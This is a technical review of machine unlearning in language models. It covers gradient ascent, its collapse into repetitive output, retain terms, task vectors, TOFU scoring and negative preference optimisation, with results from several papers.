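Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, set a strict standard for forgetting that covers a model's weights as well as its outputs. Their opening example is a program that recognises handwritten digits. Its owner could try to make it forget the digit 9 by having it answer at random between 0 and 8 whenever it sees a 9, but the weights might still contain information about 9s that someone with access to them could extract.

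By their definition, a procedure S has removed the forget set only if nobody could tell the result from a model that never trained on it. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to many different sets of weights, each with some probability. The condition is

KL( P(S(w) | all data) ‖ P(S₀(w) | retain set) ) = 0

Here w denotes the trained weights, and S₀ is a procedure that does not use the forget set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. Replacing the weights with any fixed set of numbers would meet the condition but ruin the model, so Golatkar and colleagues minimise the divergence and the loss on the retain set together.

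They find an exact solution for an idealised case. If the loss is a quadratic function of the weights and training has run to completion, the update

new weights = old weights − B⁻¹ × gradient of the retain loss

gives the weights that training on the retain set alone would have reached. B is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves. At the end of training the gradients of the retain loss and the forget loss cancel out, so the same update can also take this form:

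new weights = old weights + B⁻¹ × gradient of the forget loss

This update is gradient ascent on the forget set, with B⁻¹ in place of the step size. A model with a single weight w shows why the step size matters. Suppose the retain loss is (w − 1)² and the forget loss is (w − 3)². Training on both gives w = 2, and training on the retain set alone gives w = 1. B is 2, so the correct step size is 0.5.

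| Ascent steps | w | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | −5 | 64 | 36 |

One gradient-ascent step reaches the retrained model exactly. Further steps keep raising the forget loss, but they move the model away from the retrained one and worsen its performance on the data it should retain.

Real networks do not have quadratic losses, so Golatkar and colleagues add random noise to the weights to hide the information that the update fails to remove. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody can compute the second derivatives for a large language model. Plain gradient ascent does not use B, so it gives no indication of how far to move the weights.

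UNSIR, another method for image classifiers, by Tarun and colleagues, also does not use plain gradient ascent. According to *MUBox* (2025), it searches for noise that maximizes the classifier's error on one class, uses that noise to damage the weights, and then repairs the classifier with a few passes over the retained data. For plain gradient ascent, later authors tend to cite *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi and colleagues, 2022).

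### Memorised passages

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied plain gradient ascent to text that a language model had memorised, which might include someone's address or phone number. For a passage of tokens x_1 to x_T, training maximises the ordinary loss:

−Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Their loss has no retain term. What limits the damage is a stopping rule based on two measures:

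- **Extraction likelihood:** the program gives the model the beginning of the passage and lets it continue by greedy decoding. It counts how many of the ten-token sequences in the continuation also occur in the rest of the passage, and averages the result over every possible starting point.
- **Memorisation accuracy:** this is the share of tokens in the passage that the model ranks first when it sees all the preceding ones.

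Training stops once both measures are below their averages on text the model was not trained on. For the largest model, these averages were 5.5% and 34.0%. He and Glass had used a similar threshold three years earlier.

The models were three sizes of GPT-Neo, and the passages came from a public collection of 15,000 known to be easy to extract from models of this kind. The table gives averages over five runs, each on 32 passages. Each pair shows the figures before and after unlearning. F1 is out of 100 and averaged over four collections of conversations.

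| Weights | Extraction likelihood | Memorisation accuracy | Accuracy on nine tasks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 30.9%, 1.0% | 77.4%, 27.4% | 43.4%, 39.9% | 9.4, 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6%, 1.9% | 92.2%, 30.4% | 49.8%, 49.7% | 11.5, 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4%, 1.6% | 93.4%, 31.0% | 52.3%, 51.9% | 11.5, 11.1 |

Jang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models lose little or nothing fits the largest model but not the middle one, which lost a quarter of its F1 while its accuracy on the nine tasks barely changed. In most of those tasks, the model chooses between given answers, so its accuracy may not reflect damage to its writing. Such damage appears in one printed example. Before unlearning, the middle model could recite a publisher's list of addresses, but afterwards it broke off partway through and continued with, "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome."

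Training took very few updates. Each batch contained the whole forget set, so one pass over the data was one update, and the largest model reached the threshold after about 11. This is probably a large part of why gradient ascent without a retain term did so little harm.

The method damaged the model more when it removed more text at once. When Jang and colleagues removed 128 passages together from the largest model, its average accuracy on the nine tasks fell from 52.3% to between 34.8% and 50.2%, depending on the run. In the worst run, its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 62.2% to 0.4%. Removing the same number of passages in four successive groups of 32 barely reduced accuracy. Later groups needed only one or two updates, perhaps because the passages resembled each other.

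Perplexity on ordinary text rose even where accuracy on the tasks did not fall. Jang and colleagues suspect that gradient ascent flattens the model's probabilities without changing which token is most probable. Ren and Sutherland's experiments suggest that once the unwanted text is improbable, the model's top choices instead become more probable. Perplexity would rise in either case, since a more confident model gives the actual next token an even lower probability when its top choice is wrong.

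### Harmful replies

A year later, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used gradient ascent on harmful replies. Among later work on unlearning, this is the closest match to negative training. The forget set consists of prompts with harmful replies, and neither the prompts nor the replies need to come from the model's training data. Each update combines three gradients:

1. **Ascent on the harmful reply.** The program raises the ordinary loss on the tokens of the reply, given the prompt. It leaves out the tokens of the prompt itself, which Yao and colleagues found much more effective than including them.
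2. **Training on a mismatched reply.** The program pairs the harmful prompt with a reply to some unrelated, harmless question and takes an ordinary descent step on it. The reply makes no sense as an answer, but it is grammatical.
3. **Keeping normal behaviour.** On harmless prompts, the program penalises the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the new model's.

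He and Glass had used ordinary training on normal data for the last of these purposes. Yao and colleagues tried that too, but found it did not protect the model well enough. They also found that the harmless examples should have the same format as the harmful ones. If the forget set contains questions and the retain set contains passages from books, the model may simply learn to respond badly to questions.

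Yao and colleagues did not use a stopping threshold like those of He and Glass or Jang and colleagues. In a trial with OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, the loss on the harmful replies had risen above 60 after about 200 batches, but the model still answered a request for insults with an insult. It stopped doing so only after about 1,000 batches, when it began answering harmful prompts with white space. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend training for three to five times as long as seems necessary from the loss. The delay probably occurs because the loss covers only the replies in the forget set, and the probability taken from them can go to other harmful replies.

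For the main experiment, Yao and colleagues took harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and harmless questions from TruthfulQA. They tested each model on 200 harmful prompts that it had not trained on. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output. Fluency measures how unlikely the output is under the original model, so lower scores are better. They gave no fluency score where more than 80% of the text was one repeated character. "Ascent" in the table includes the term that preserves normal behaviour.

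| Model | Training | Harmful replies | Diversity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | None | 53% | 0.804 | 2.723 |
| | Ascent | 3% | 0.101 | – |
| | Ascent and mismatch | 7% | 0.818 | 1.564 |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5% | 0.809 | 2.742 |
| | Ascent | 4% | 0.271 | – |
| | Ascent and mismatch | 4% | 0.218 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 51.5% | 0.358 | 0.796 |
| | Ascent | 1% | 0.955 | 1.303 |
| | Ascent and mismatch | 3% | 0.167 | – |

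Harmful replies became rare in all six cases, but in four of them the model mostly repeated a single character. The diversity scores in the other two do not prove that the replies were good. Llama's score of 0.955 after ascent is far above the original model's, but a string of unrelated characters would score just as well. Yao and colleagues describe the outputs overall as mostly white space or nonsense. They call the fluency score perplexity, but perplexity cannot fall below 1, so the figures may be its logarithm.

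"Large Language Model Unlearning" accepts nonsensical replies because it assumes that the developer has no good replies to train on. It argues that a harmless, meaningless reply is then the best anyone can expect. Tianxing He and James Glass worked with the same kind of data but wanted their chatbots to stay fluent.

Unlearning did less damage to replies to harmless questions. A reward model scored the quality of OPT-1.3B's replies at −3.60 before unlearning, −3.84 after ascent and −2.98 with mismatched replies. Llama's score fell from −3.34 to −4.25 after ascent and to −3.44 with mismatched replies. However, with mismatched replies, Llama's answers to harmless questions became much less similar to the original model's.

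Yao and colleagues report that gradient ascent gave better results than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training models on people's preferences, in 2% of the computing time. On new harmful prompts, OPT-1.3B gave harmful replies 7.5% of the time after RLHF and 3% after ascent. But its diversity score was 0.876 after RLHF and 0.101 after ascent, so the comparison is between a model that wrote varied text and one that mostly repeated a character. With mismatched replies, the harmful rate was 7%, almost the same as after RLHF. The classifier that counted harmful replies had also been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and a blank reply contains nothing for it to flag.

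Yao and colleagues removed most of the nonsense by replacing the mismatched replies with the sentence "I can't assist it". OPT-1.3B then gave harmful replies 3% of the time, with a diversity of 0.816. This version is close to the baked-in safety method that Xu and colleagues tested in 2020, with a penalty added. The published scores do not include how often the model refused harmless questions, a common failure of such methods.

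### Making a behaviour rare and matching a retrained model

Golatkar and colleagues wanted a model indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. Yao and colleagues state that this is not their goal and that they want outputs as different as possible from the harmful replies. Researchers call both aims unlearning, but gradient ascent can achieve one while moving the model away from the other.

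Suppose a chatbot answers a hostile message with "i hate you" 10% of the time, and would do so 0.5% of the time if it had never trained on abusive conversations. Gradient ascent might lower the rate to one in a billion. That is excellent if the aim is to make the insult rare, but it is far below the 0.5% rate of a model retrained without the abuse. Similarly, in the example with one weight, the forget loss kept rising long after the model had passed the retrained one.

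An unnaturally low probability can also reveal which data was deleted. Golatkar and colleagues warn that judging forgetting by the loss can make an example more noticeable, which they call the "Streisand effect". The stopping rule of Jang and colleagues allows this because it sets only an upper limit on how well the model can predict a deleted passage. When they removed one passage at a time from the largest model, the model then predicted between 3% and 30% of the passage's tokens correctly, compared with an average of 34% in unseen text. These figures don't prove that the removed passages stood out, since some passages are harder to predict than others.

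Testing whether an unlearned model matches one retrained without the forgotten data requires training that second model. TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, makes this practical because researchers teach an existing model about the authors in a short stage of training, which they can repeat with some authors left out. The test compares the scores that the two models give to possible answers to determine whether the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report that gradient ascent never passed when the task was to forget 10% of the authors. Gradient ascent often led to gibberish, whereas a model that had never read about an author would probably invent a fluent, wrong answer.

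Matching a model retrained without the unwanted data does not by itself make a behaviour rare. Most of the malicious sentences that passed He and Glass's strictest test on the Ubuntu chatbot were not in its training data, so there were no copies of them to remove.

The distinction also matters for what remains in the weights. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, cite Lee and colleagues (2024), who studied a model after direct preference optimization had made it less toxic. The parts of the network that promote toxic text were largely unchanged, but many small changes elsewhere kept the model from activating them. The models that Coalson and colleagues trained with a penalty also produced toxic text again when the researchers altered the models' internal activity. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists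 a suppressed but recoverable skill as the characteristic failure of unlearning for safety, and adds that better behaviour alone does not establish that anything has been removed.

Atil and colleagues go further and argue that toxicity and dangerous knowledge need different training objectives. Earlier research had traced factual recall to particular token positions and ranges of layers, but toxicity seems to be more spread out. They trained a simple classifier at each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B to detect toxic text from the model's internal activity, and classifiers at different layers mostly relied on different directions.

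They started from RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge. It pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set towards a random direction and keeps its activity on the retain set close to the original. Using their version of this objective against toxicity lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. They then designed a loss for toxicity, which removes the toxic direction from the activity at nine layers:

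forget loss = Σ_i (h_i · d_i)²

Here h_i is the activity at layer i on the last token of a toxic text, and d_i is the direction the classifier found there. The loss is zero when the activity has no component in the toxic direction. With this loss, toxicity fell by 6–24% across four models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

Their combined score multiplies the absence of toxicity by accuracy on a general knowledge test, corrected for guessing. It rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three models. This is limited evidence that the two problems always need different losses, because only one objective designed for knowledge failed, and Atil and colleagues did not test gradient ascent or the unlikelihood loss. However, Korbak and colleagues' results also suggest that the problems need different losses, since unlikelihood training made their models resist being provoked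 into producing toxic text but not into revealing personal information.

The new loss acts on the models' internal activity, but Atil and colleagues judge it by the text the models write. Their results therefore show that the models wrote toxic text less often, not that they lost the ability to write it.

### What the later papers cite

Negative training came before these methods and used the same update. It also addressed much the same problem as Yao and colleagues. This doesn't show that it influenced the later methods, but the papers' reference lists provide some evidence about whether it did.

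Jang and colleagues cite neither He and Glass nor the unlikelihood paper by Welleck and colleagues. They present their work as an extension of unlearning for image classifiers, such as that of Golatkar and colleagues, and believe they are the first to unlearn specific sequences of tokens in a language model. They did know other work from the laboratory behind the unlikelihood loss, since they measured F1 on dialogue datasets whose creators include Margaret Li, Y-Lan Boureau and Jason Weston, all co-authors of *Don't Say That!*.

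Yao and colleagues credit gradient ascent to Thudi and colleagues and also cite Tarun and colleagues. They don't cite He and Glass, the unlikelihood paper, or Jang and colleagues. In the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, they write that no method for unlearning in large language models existed before theirs, although Jang and colleagues had published one a year earlier. A paper's absence from their reference list is therefore weak evidence about that paper. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a gentler alternative to gradient ascent in 2024, credit the original method to Jang and Yao and trace their own loss to direct preference optimization. They don't mention the 2019 work either.

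One paper, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), connects the two lines of research. It described reducing toxicity as "unlearning" five months before Jang and colleagues published their method, and Sean Welleck was also the first author of the unlikelihood paper. Quark samples text from the model, scores it with Perspective and sorts it into five groups by toxicity. It then trains the model on all the groups with a marker for each, much as in conditional training and without gradient ascent, and adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

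Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 with 10,000 harmless prompts and 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 3.5%, while the perplexity of the output under a larger model rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. Both the training and the evaluation used Perspective's toxicity scores, but human raters also judged Quark's text less toxic in 21% of comparisons and the original model's less toxic in 7%, with the rest ties. The toxic examples were useful even without a penalty, since training only on the least toxic group cut toxicity further, to 1.4%, but raised perplexity to 21.9 and made the text much less varied.

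The Quark paper used the unlikelihood loss only against repetition, where it worked well in combination with Quark. On a five-point scale, raters gave text from the combination 3.87 overall, compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood alone and 2.77 for Quark alone. The paper's review of earlier work lists unlikelihood among methods that keep a model from learning bad behaviour, not among methods of unlearning.

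Yao and colleagues cite Quark, which uses the unlikelihood loss, and took their fluency measure from it. They don't mention its use of unlikelihood, and they set Quark aside in a footnote because it needs good examples as well as bad ones. They may also have taken the idea of unlearning a behaviour from Quark, but the citation isn't evidence that they took the loss from it.

Later researchers more likely rediscovered the shared update than borrowed it from He and Glass. He and Glass derived it from the expected risk of a bad reply, while Jang and Yao explain it as training in reverse. Reversing the sign of the standard loss is also so simple that several groups could have thought of it separately. The later researchers may have known of negative training without citing it, but nothing in their papers suggests that they built on it. Subsequent papers have mostly repeated the same credits.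 *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) attributes gradient ascent to Thudi and colleagues, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) credits Jang and colleagues.

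## How gradient ascent destroys fluency

Yao and colleagues accepted white space and repeated characters as replies to harmful prompts. Gradient ascent can do the same damage to everything else a model writes. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. It compares several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, with gradient ascent as a baseline for its own method.

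The toxic training text came from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, and included only comments rated above 0.8. After each kind of training, the model generated 1,000 continuations of "I don't care if this is controversial", and the researchers used the Detoxify classifier to count how many were toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

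| GPT-2 Large | Toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Ordinary training on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Ordinary training on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. A perplexity above 10 billion means that the model concentrates its probability on the wrong tokens. The squeezing effect, in which the most probable tokens absorb the rest of the probability, fits this result much better than the flattening of probabilities that Jang and colleagues suspected. Flattening alone could not raise perplexity above about 50,000.

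The two smaller GPT-2 models that Ilharco and colleagues tested also ended with no toxic output and a perplexity above 10 billion. Their output had an average Detoxify toxicity score of 0.00. GPT-2 Large's output averaged 0.45, up from 0.06 before training, though Detoxify classed none of it as toxic. These scores probably mean very little on text this broken.

Ordinary training on the same toxic comments raised perplexity by only 0.2, so the damage to the model's English came from reversing the sign of the loss, not from the comments themselves.

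### Task vectors and training settings

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after training on some task and its weights before. If training on toxic comments moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in the task vector is +0.03. Negating the vector means subtracting it from the original model, which would move this weight to 0.47. Ilharco and colleagues trained a model to be more toxic, multiplied the resulting task vector by a scaling factor between 0 and 1, and subtracted it from the original model. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the direction matters.

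The training made five passes over the comments in batches of 32, using AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate (step size) of 0.00001. Ilharco and colleagues write out the gradient-ascent loss only for their image experiments, where it is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed and no added terms. They mention no retain term or stopping rule for the text experiments.

The comparison with the negated task vector is somewhat unfair. The researchers chose the largest scaling factor that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original, so the negated vector's perplexity of 16.9 is partly a result of that choice. Gradient ascent ran for all five passes without a similar limit.

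In the image experiments, the researchers also tried weakening the effect of gradient ascent after training, by using weights partway between those of the original model and the ascent-trained one. This greatly reduced the damage to accuracy on unrelated images, and it balanced forgetting and general accuracy better than negated task vectors did. Gradient ascent had apparently moved the weights in a useful direction but much too far. The researchers do not report this test for text, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-2.

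### A constant push and no stopping point

Yin and colleagues point out that gradient ascent has no stationary point (a set of weights where the gradient is zero and training settles), because the loss can rise without limit. The result therefore depends entirely on when training stops.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of the field by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), concludes that gradient ascent takes a model along a new path, although researchers often justify the method as running training backwards. The GPT-2 result, a perplexity above 10 billion, supports this conclusion. Reversing the original training would lead back towards an untrained network, whose predictions are close to uniform and whose perplexity would be only near 50,000.

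The speed of the movement also matters. Suppose a model has a single weight and chooses between two replies that start out equally likely. The weight equals the log-odds of the unwanted reply, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that reply's probability. With a step size of 1, training lowers the weight as follows.

| Steps | Log-odds under gradient ascent | Log-odds under unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.6 | −2.3 |
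| 100 | −98.6 | −4.6 |
| 1,000 | −998.6 | −6.9 |

After 100 steps, the unwanted reply has a probability of about 1% under unlikelihood training and about 1 in 10^43 under gradient ascent. Each further step of gradient ascent moves the weight as far as the one before.

Zhang and colleagues, who named this failure catastrophic collapse, prove a more general version for logistic regression, a classifier with two labels and one weight per input feature. They assume that there are no more forget examples than features and that the examples are nearly perpendicular, so that training on one hardly affects the rest. Under gradient ascent, the change in the classifier's outputs on the forget set then grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under the loss they propose instead, it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, much like the unlikelihood column above.

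The theorem covers only outputs on the forget set, so it does not explain why outputs on other text get worse. Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. Gradient ascent soon brought the model's predictions on the forget set very close to those of a retrained model. With more steps, its predictions on the retain set kept moving further from the retrained model's, even when the loss included a retain term.

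### Growing logits and weights

In a language model, training can change the log-odds only through many layers of weights. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what must happen in those layers if the loss keeps rising.

As gradient ascent raises the loss without limit, the logits must also grow without limit. The loss on a token can be large only if some other token has a much higher logit. With a vocabulary of 50,000, for example, a loss of 100 requires a gap of at least 89 between the two logits.

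Their main theorem concerns the last layer, which multiplies its weights by the previous layer's activations to produce the logits. If those activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit; otherwise, the gradients for the weights must become arbitrarily large at some steps. A second theorem extends the instability to earlier layers.

The proofs cover a multilayer perceptron, which is a plain stack of layers like the feedforward blocks in a Transformer, but not the attention layers that connect one token to another. They also assume pure gradient ascent that continues indefinitely, so they show where the weights are heading but not whether the weights get far enough in a few hundred steps to cause harm.

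Garg and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a language model with over a billion weights, by combining gradient ascent on 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors with ordinary training on the rest. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Within 1,000 steps, the size of the gradient in the feedforward layers had reached about 100,000. The weights and gradients of the attention layers grew far less.

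The push on any single logit never exceeds 1, so a gradient this large must come from the weights between the logits and that layer, which multiply the push during backpropagation. Adam rescales gradients, so a larger gradient would not produce proportionally larger steps. But if the ascent gradient becomes thousands of times larger than the gradient from the retain term, the combined step will mostly follow the ascent gradient. This may be one reason a retain term sometimes fails to protect a model, although Garg and colleagues do not test it.

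### Damage to unrelated text

The damage spreads to other text because the model uses the same weights for all text. He and Glass saw this when common words became improbable in normal sentences. Toxic comments consist mostly of such words, and Ilharco and colleagues ran gradient ascent for five passes with nothing to restore the words' probability. The lost probability tends to go to whatever token the model already favours. If the same few tokens gain in many contexts, the model ends up repeating them everywhere.

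Newer methods still commonly produce this kind of repetition. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient ascent and several gentler related methods on dangerous biological knowledge, and found severe losses of ability and output full of repeated, abnormal tokens.

They also show that a collapsed model can look well behaved. They added "I don't know" as an extra option to multiple-choice questions, and models from the gradient-ascent family chose it far more often than models unlearned in other ways. When they shuffled the options, the rate fell towards chance, because the models had been choosing a position on the list regardless of what it contained.

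### How quickly collapse happens

Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 2 7B unlearn two of TOFU's 200 authors. The model's answers about those authors most closely matched a retrained model's after six updates. Further updates made the match drastically worse, even with a retain term. The researchers found no pattern for predicting when to stop.

When Yin and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU, the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps, the model produced noise, and its utility score was 0.000. Because that score is the harmonic mean of nine measures, one value near zero is enough to bring it to zero. But in the results that Garg and colleagues compile for Phi-1.5, utility fell from 0.52 to 0.00, and the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on questions it was supposed to retain also fell, from 0.92 to 0.01.

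Garg and colleagues also list results for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights that match those of Jang and colleagues, who used a stopping rule but no retain term. Perplexity rose from 11.5 to 15.8, a 37% increase that is substantial but tiny compared with the increase for GPT-2.

A retain term usually reduces the damage. With one, GPT-Neo's perplexity ended at 10.8, slightly better than before unlearning, and Phi-1.5 had a utility of 0.36 instead of zero. In tests by Yin and colleagues, a Llama model with 1 billion weights kept a utility of 0.470, but the version with 8 billion weights collapsed under the same kind of training. Its answers about real authors and world facts had almost no overlap with the correct ones.

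### A baseline called "unlikelihood"

The paper that introduced direct preference optimization contains a frequently overlooked case of the same failure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, compare their method with a baseline that they call unlikelihood, and cite Welleck and colleagues for it. They describe it as maximising the log-probability of the preferred reply while minimising the log-probability of the rejected one:

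loss = −log p(preferred reply) + α × log p(rejected reply)

The second term is gradient ascent. The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues would instead be −log(1 − p) for each token, which has little further effect once the token is improbable. By this description, the baseline is closer to the negative training of He and Glass, combined with ordinary training on good replies.

The gradient of direct preference optimization is the difference between the gradients for the two replies, multiplied by a weight that shrinks once the model ranks the pair correctly. Removing the weight gives the gradient of the loss above with α set to 1. Rafailov and colleagues warn that this unweighted version can make a model degenerate, and they cite the samples from the "unlikelihood" baseline as evidence.

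The samples are summaries of Reddit posts. One starts with "girl when when when" and repeats little but "when" until it ends. Another starts with a few words about an old woman tripping, then repeats "when" too. Rafailov and colleagues left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its outputs were mostly meaningless, which they blame on "unconstrained likelihood minimization". They kept it only for a simpler task, in which GPT-2 Large continued film reviews in a positive tone, and tried values of α between 0.05 and 1.

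Despite the method's name, these samples are evidence against gradient ascent, not unlikelihood training. They also show that ordinary training on good replies to the same prompts may not prevent collapse. Rafailov and colleagues do not state which α produced the samples, so a smaller penalty might have done less damage.

### Why the chatbots of 2019 stayed fluent

He and Glass used the same ascent step on malicious sentences, but their chatbots lost little fluency. Across all their runs against malicious sentences, perplexity rose from 59.49 to at most 63.37 on Ubuntu and from 42.81 to at most 43.51 on Switchboard. It varied more on OpenSubtitles, where it started at 70.81 and ended between 68.77 and 77.90. No experiment isolates the reason the damage was so small, so the explanation that follows is inferred from differences between the studies.

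The stopping rule is probably the most important difference. On Ubuntu, ascent on a sentence ended when the loss on one of its words passed about 4, whereas Yao and colleagues let the average loss on harmful replies rise above 60. The rule also excluded most sentences from ascent, since only 82 of the 500 on the Ubuntu training list qualified before negative training. Ilharco and colleagues applied gradient ascent to every toxic comment five times. They do not give the number of updates, but Civil Comments contains nearly two million comments, and five passes over 1% of them would take about 3,000 updates. The GPT-Neo results support this explanation, because a similar rule kept the damage moderate there without a retain term.

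The retain term probably mattered too, since He and Glass found that ascent alone was not enough, though they give no figures. Coalson and colleagues also combined gradient ascent with ordinary training, and kept the damage small in finished models. But a retain term did not keep the damage small in the 8-billion-weight Llama model or the summaries in the study by Rafailov and colleagues, so it can hardly be the whole explanation.

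The choice of test data may also have made the 2019 models look better. He and Glass measured perplexity on conversations from the same collection that supplied the normal training data, so the ordinary training steps directly improved performance on the test. Ilharco and colleagues, by contrast, trained on comments and tested on Wikipedia. The small 2019 chatbots had also learned only from their one collection, so they had few other abilities for negative training to damage.

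The learning rates are hard to compare because the optimizers differed. He and Glass used 0.01, a thousand times the rate for GPT-2, but their updates were proportional to the gradient, while AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate even when the gradient is small. Their rate was a hundredth of the chatbots' initial training rate for Ubuntu and Switchboard and a tenth for OpenSubtitles, where perplexity rose most. The higher relative rate may explain the larger rise, but OpenSubtitles also had the most malicious sentences above the threshold, and those needed more ascent.

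Model size does not consistently predict how much a model degrades. Larger models degraded less in the experiments of Jang and colleagues, all three sizes of GPT-2 collapsed, and the largest model degraded most in the tests by Yin and colleagues. Confidence may matter more than size. The squeezing effect is weaker in a chatbot with a perplexity of 59, which spreads its probability over many words, than in GPT-2 Large, which has a perplexity of 16. Separating these causes would require running negative training on the same chatbot, first without the threshold and then without the normal data.

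## Repairs to gradient ascent and their precedents

He and Glass kept their chatbots fluent with a stopping rule, a list of exempt words and training on normal data. Unlearning researchers have since added similar safeguards to gradient ascent, usually more elaborate ones. They have tested most of these repairs on TOFU, so nearly all the results depend on how TOFU scores a model.

### How TOFU scores a model

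For TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

Model utility combines nine measures of how well the model still answers other questions, including some about real authors and world facts. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the removed authors. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as success, because the difference between the two models is then not statistically significant. This threshold is easier to pass when the forget set is small. When two authors are removed, the test uses only 40 questions, too few to detect a moderate difference.

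### Retain terms

The simplest repair, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = ordinary loss on the retain set − λ × ordinary loss on the forget set

He and Glass did the same in 2019, but alternated the two steps instead of adding them. Yao and colleagues used a second version, which penalises the KL divergence from the original model on the retain set. This preserves the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary training only raises the probability of the token in the text. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* that the KL term protected Llama 2 7B more strongly than ordinary training did, and they recommend it as the default.

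Adding a KL term to gradient ascent does not reliably prevent collapse. In their tests, unlearning two authors lowered the model's utility from 0.635 to 0.538, and unlearning ten lowered it to zero. Li, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the ascent term tends to dominate the combined update.

An entry in SemEval-2025, a set of language-processing competitions, had a similar outcome. Lai and Chen (2025), in *NEKO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, combined gradient ascent with a KL term weighted five times as heavily and trained a one-billion-parameter model for 500 steps. The model scored 22.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Its combined score on the competition's own forgetting and retention tasks was 0.0, and the entry came 15th of 24.

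Lai and Chen nevertheless conclude that the model forgot well, because it scored 0.824 out of 1 for resistance to membership inference. This attack uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. But a collapsed model has a high loss on nearly everything, so it could resist the attack without forgetting anything in particular.

*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes the second-place entry, which merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. The entry scored 0.944 on the same tasks, but it used a model with 7 billion weights. Its overall score, the average of that score and two others, was 0.487, so the other two add up to only about 0.52. One of those two measures resistance to membership inference, which must therefore have been much lower than 0.824.

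Garg and colleagues keep gradient difference but limit how much the weights can change. They pass every change LoRA makes to a weight through a bounded function, such as a sine, so no weight can move more than a fixed distance however long the ascent continues.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) takes several fast descent steps on the retain set before each small forgetting step. It also raises the weight of the retain term whenever the retain-set loss exceeds a budget, and lowers it only slowly afterwards. He and Glass, by contrast, alternated single steps and kept λ fixed.

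### Negative preference optimisation

A retain term leaves the ascent itself unchanged. Zhang and colleagues instead designed a loss whose gradient shrinks as the model unlearns. They derived it from direct preference optimization by dropping the preferred reply, and called it negative preference optimization (NPO).

Let P be the probability that the model currently gives to a whole unwanted answer, and P_ref the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

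(2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = P / P_ref

The developer chooses β, a positive number. P_ref is fixed, so the gradient of r^β is β × r^β × ∇log P. Differentiating the logarithm then gives

∇loss = w × ∇log P, where w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

Gradient ascent uses ∇log P alone, so w is the weight that NPO puts on the gradient-ascent step. At the start, r and w are both 1, so NPO's first step is identical to that of gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less probable, w falls towards zero. As β approaches zero, r^β approaches 1 for any r, and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

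| Answer's probability relative to the original | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1/100 | 0.020 | 0.77 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

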